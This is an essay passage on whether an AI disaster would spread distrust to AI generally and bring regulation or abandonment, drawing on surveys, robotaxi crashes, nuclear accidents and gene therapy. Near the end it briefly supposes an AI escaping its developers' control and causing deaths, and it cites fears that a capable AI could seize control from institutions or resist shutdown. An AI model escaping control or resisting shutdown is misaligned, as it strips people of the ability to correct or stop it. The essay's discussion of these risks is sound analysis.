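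The type of mistake may also matter. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much when an AI fails at something humans find easy. An AI that drove into a wall in daylight might therefore damage trust more than one that missed a rare tumour, even if the second mistake were more common.

### Do people stop using what they distrust?

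Spillover threatens a technology only if distrust changes what people do. Longoni and colleagues asked some participants whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it. Those who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing than those who had read about a person's failure, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. But in the experiment on disability benefits, their average answer was 3.15 on a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely). They still leaned towards applying, so people who need the money may accept a system they distrust.

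Surveys since 2023 show a similar split between opinion and use. The table combines yearly figures on concern about AI from McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, with Pew Research Center's yearly figures on ChatGPT use.

| Year | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | US adults who have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
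| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

The wording of the ChatGPT question changed slightly in 2026, but not enough to explain a rise this large. Concern rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed almost level while use more than doubled. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, although they use AI more than older adults do.

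Trust in AI companies is also low, and has not changed as use has grown. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while the share using chatbots rose from 33 to 49 per cent. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025, and 69 per cent expected AI to weaken the bonds between people.

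Distrust does keep some people from using chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the half of adults who never use them why. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next.

The second half of 2026 was a harder test. Pandey describes a "trust collapse" that began in July with news of a security breach involving OpenAI at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. More revelations and public warnings from AI engineers followed. Yet ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the two months before early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Those users are spread around the world, and many may never have heard of the breach.

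This is good evidence that people will use AI while worrying about it. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a sudden disaster with many deaths, which could change behaviour in a way that years of mild unease have not. In many cases, the frightened people would also not be the ones deciding whether to use AI. An employer chooses the office software, and a benefits claimant cannot choose whether an algorithm calculates the payment. If public trust collapsed, much of this use would stop only if employers and benefits agencies were persuaded to give it up.

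### Scattered harms and suspected ones

flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a blog post answering Wooldridge, objects that the AI disaster has already happened, one victim at a time. Its examples include denied insurance claims, car crashes and chatbots that drive people towards suicide. Each case ends in a separate lawsuit or a quiet settlement, so the harms never form a single image like that of the burning airship.

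This is a plausible reason why AI has had no Hindenburg moment so far, and the unfilmed and mostly forgotten crash of the *Akron* supports it. But the title exaggerates in saying that nobody cares. Scattered harms can slowly turn opinion against a technology, and half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI without having seen any such image. According to Pandey, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November 2026 elections, though some may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

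People could also blame AI for a disaster it didn't cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the cluster drew attention to AI, although the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack was responsible. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. There was an indirect link, because organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can cause faults.

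Everyone at Lakehurst could see which machine had burned. But if banks or air traffic control failed, people might suspect AI for weeks before investigators could determine whether it was involved.

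## Would a collapse of trust bring regulation or abandonment?

Abandonment is the most severe of several things that can follow a loss of trust. From mildest to harshest, the possible outcomes are:

1. Repair. The makers fix the fault and people go on using the technology, as they did after de Havilland gave the Comet a thicker skin.
2. New rules. Every maker has to meet them, like the fatigue tests on complete cabins that Britain began to require in 1956.
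3. A temporary or local ban, such as the 37-day grounding of the DC-10.
4. Phase-out. A government sets an end date and lets existing machines run until then.
5. Abandonment. Use and development stop everywhere, as they did for the rigid airship.

One accident can lead to different outcomes in different countries. These outcomes also overlap, because a rule that makes a technology too expensive to build can have much the same effect as a ban.

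### Alarm and organised advocates

The psychologist Paul Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) why a small accident can cause more alarm than a large one. People particularly fear hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, or that are new or hard to observe. They may take an accident involving one as a signal that worse is coming. A train crash can kill many people with little wider effect, because people understand trains and don't expect the next crash to be far worse. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, but it was very costly for the whole nuclear industry.

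On this account, an AI failure with few victims could cause great alarm, since AI is new and even its makers can't fully explain how it works. Daily use may reduce that alarm by making AI familiar. But people who are used to chatbots may still be frightened by an AI that controls a power grid.

Alarm alone doesn't produce a law. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage in Alaska and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island accident, which did less tangible damage and happened when politicians were already polarised over nuclear power, had less concrete results. The comparison suggests that a disaster is most useful to people who have already organised and drafted a proposal.

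*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes more influence to the accident, arguing that the public successfully demanded more regulation. Both accounts can be right. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, could impose new requirements on power plants without a new law from Congress. The United States has no comparable agency for AI in general, but it has regulators for cars.

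### Robotaxis

Those regulators have already dealt with two serious accidents involving self-driving cars. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests. Uber resumed testing on a smaller scale that December, and in 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

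The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so it is unclear how much the accident influenced the decision.

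California did not suspend the permits of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by late October it operated in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The accidents contributed to the end of one company's robotaxi business, and perhaps another's, but use of the technology grew. The regulators judged each company separately, whereas participants in the spillover experiments tended to blame a whole category.

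In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. On 6 November 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the agency occurred after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the fix. The recall filing mentioned no collisions. A repair that looked complete may have missed part of the problem, as with the Comet after its first inquiry.

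So far this has not stopped Waymo's growth. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 per cent fewer than in June. Freeway trips resumed at the end of July, and rides reached a record of about 357,000 a week in September. Collisions of any severity fell from about ten per million miles in the second quarter to six in the third.

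These passengers could easily have taken a taxi with a human driver, so their return is encouraging for AI. But no robotaxi accident has killed dozens of people, and none has involved a whole fleet failing at once, as in Wooldridge's example of a lethal software update. Waymo also has a rich parent company, Alphabet. The division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, and a poorer owner might have left the business, as General Motors did.

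### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the strongest case for lasting damage, although its decline in the United States began before any famous accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident at Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* notes that US nuclear output still more than doubled by 1990, thanks to plants approved before 1977, and then stayed roughly flat.

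The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. A reactor exploded and burned in the open air, spreading radioactive fallout across much of Europe. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) studied 34 countries that have had nuclear plants, comparing how many operating reactors each gained per year before and after the accident. The average gain fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors a year, depending on whether they adjusted for national income or long-run trends. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the others, it fell by at most about 0.3.

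The timing makes it hard to know how much of the fall Chernobyl caused. Reactors take years to build, so the number opening in the late 1980s depended largely on orders placed about a decade earlier, and by 1978 American utilities had almost stopped ordering. Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, which made the alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. But *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the research, reports that construction delays grew in democracies, so the accident could still have held up plants already under way. Chernobyl probably made the slowdown deeper and longer, but the before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from other changes in those years.

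The paper's evidence on lobbying is more informative because it shows who used the accident. Makarin and colleagues examined votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. Companies may donate partly because of views a politician already holds, so the American figures don't prove that money changed votes. But the figures fit Birkland's account, in which organised groups turn public alarm into policy.

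Regulation did some of the damage by making new plants slower and more expensive to build. Regulators could add requirements while a plant was under construction, forcing its owners to redesign and rebuild parts of it. Makarin and colleagues report that companies worldwide have stopped work on 90 unfinished reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. The slowdown also kept older reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and incident reports show they are more prone to accidents. Blocking new plants after an accident can therefore leave people depending on less safe ones.

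After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, three rich democracies responded very differently:

- Germany soon shut about half its reactors and closed the last three in April 2023. It had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so politicians had a plan to return to.
- Japan had shut all its reactors by 2012, created a new regulator and began to restart plants under stricter rules in 2015. It had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. In early 2026 the company that owns the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor elsewhere for the first time since the disaster.
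- France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, kept nearly all its reactors. In 2022 its president announced plans for at least six more.

Germany could turn to coal, gas and renewable power, while France would have had to replace most of its electricity supply. But substitutes don't explain every country's response. Japan has little fuel of its own and still kept most of its reactors off for years. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how opposition to nuclear power in Taiwan grew together with opposition to authoritarian rule. The party that came out of that movement promised in 2016 to end nuclear power by 2025, and it shut the last reactor on schedule.

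Nuclear power shows that a technology can lose decades of growth in some countries without disappearing. Even at Chernobyl, another reactor kept producing electricity until 2000. *The Nuclear Energy Race* counts roughly 70 reactors under construction worldwide, mostly outside the West. Demand is also returning in the United States, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from a reactor due to restart at Three Mile Island, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The reactor stands beside the one that melted down.

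### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by changing the genetic material in a patient's cells. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who was managing a liver disorder with diet and drugs, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania after a severe reaction to the virus that carried the gene into his body. US regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials. A few years later, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the treatment had disturbed genes that control cell growth, and regulators paused similar studies.

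Researchers developed safer ways of delivering genes. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first in 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death. Lost trust was at most part of the reason for the delay, because the early treatments rarely worked well and the leukaemia cases revealed a real technical problem. Patients with fatal diseases and no good alternative had a strong reason to want the research to continue. Many uses of AI have easier substitutes, but a medical AI that found treatments for such diseases would have similar support.

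### Laws that could follow an AI disaster

After an AI disaster, members of Congress would already have proposals to consider, some much stricter than others. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in 2025 introduced a bill requiring such developers to submit their systems for federal testing before release. The AI company Anthropic has circulated a milder bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, that bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

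The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argues that it would criminalise some of today's AI. Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, but their sponsors can introduce them again within days.

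The kind of disaster would influence which proposal gained support. A fatal robotaxi update would build support for stricter testing of vehicle software, which car regulators could require. A model that escaped its developers' control and caused deaths would help supporters of a ban, but they would still face opposition from the many large companies that have invested heavily in AI. Nuclear power's opponents had help from fossil fuel companies, which stood to gain when utilities built fewer reactors. No industry of similar size would clearly gain from the end of AI. Testing requirements and limits on particular uses therefore look more likely than a general ban.

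The European Union could act without passing a new law. The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

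A local ban can lead a company to fix its product, as happened in Italy. In March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. But the authority was acting over privacy, and an AI that had killed people would be much harder to bring back in a month.

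### Rival countries and published models

Competition between countries makes worldwide abandonment less likely. AEI notes that China's nuclear output grew by almost 800 per cent over the past two decades, from a very low base, while American output stayed flat. If the United States stopped developing advanced AI after a disaster, China could continue, and fear of falling behind would give American politicians a reason to resume. China's leaders would face the same pressure if the disaster happened there.

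Rivalry can also hurt a technology, as it did when the United States refused to sell helium to Germany. A government could use an AI disaster as a reason to deny a rival chips or software. But rivals sometimes cooperate when an accident threatens them both. After Chernobyl, countries on both sides of the Cold War agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. A similar agreement on AI would be regulation rather than a step towards abandonment.

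If a published (open-weight) model helped someone cause a disaster, a ban could not remove the copies people had already made, and the model's makers could not force those people to install a safer version. This protects the technology from abandonment, but because governments couldn't reach every copy, they might choose harsher rules. They might forbid companies to publish new models or restrict access to the data centres needed to run the largest ones.

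### A much larger disaster

An AI disaster could be far larger than any of these accidents. If one killed millions of people, the history of airliners and robotaxis would be little help in predicting what came next. Governments might shut down data centres before anyone knew the cause, especially if they feared a second attack or believed the system was still running.

A general shutdown could still be temporary. On 11 September 2001, US authorities ordered every civil aircraft in the country to land, and began letting airliners fly again two days later. They could do this because they understood how the hijackers had used the aircraft and could tighten security quickly. After an AI disaster, authorities might be unable to confirm that the danger had passed. Hospitals, banks and power companies that relied on AI would press for its return, while survivors might support a ban that had seemed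 unthinkable before.

All five outcomes also assume that people can still choose. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI could take control from human institutions or resist being shut down. In that case a loss of public trust would make little difference, because the public could no longer enforce a rule or a ban.
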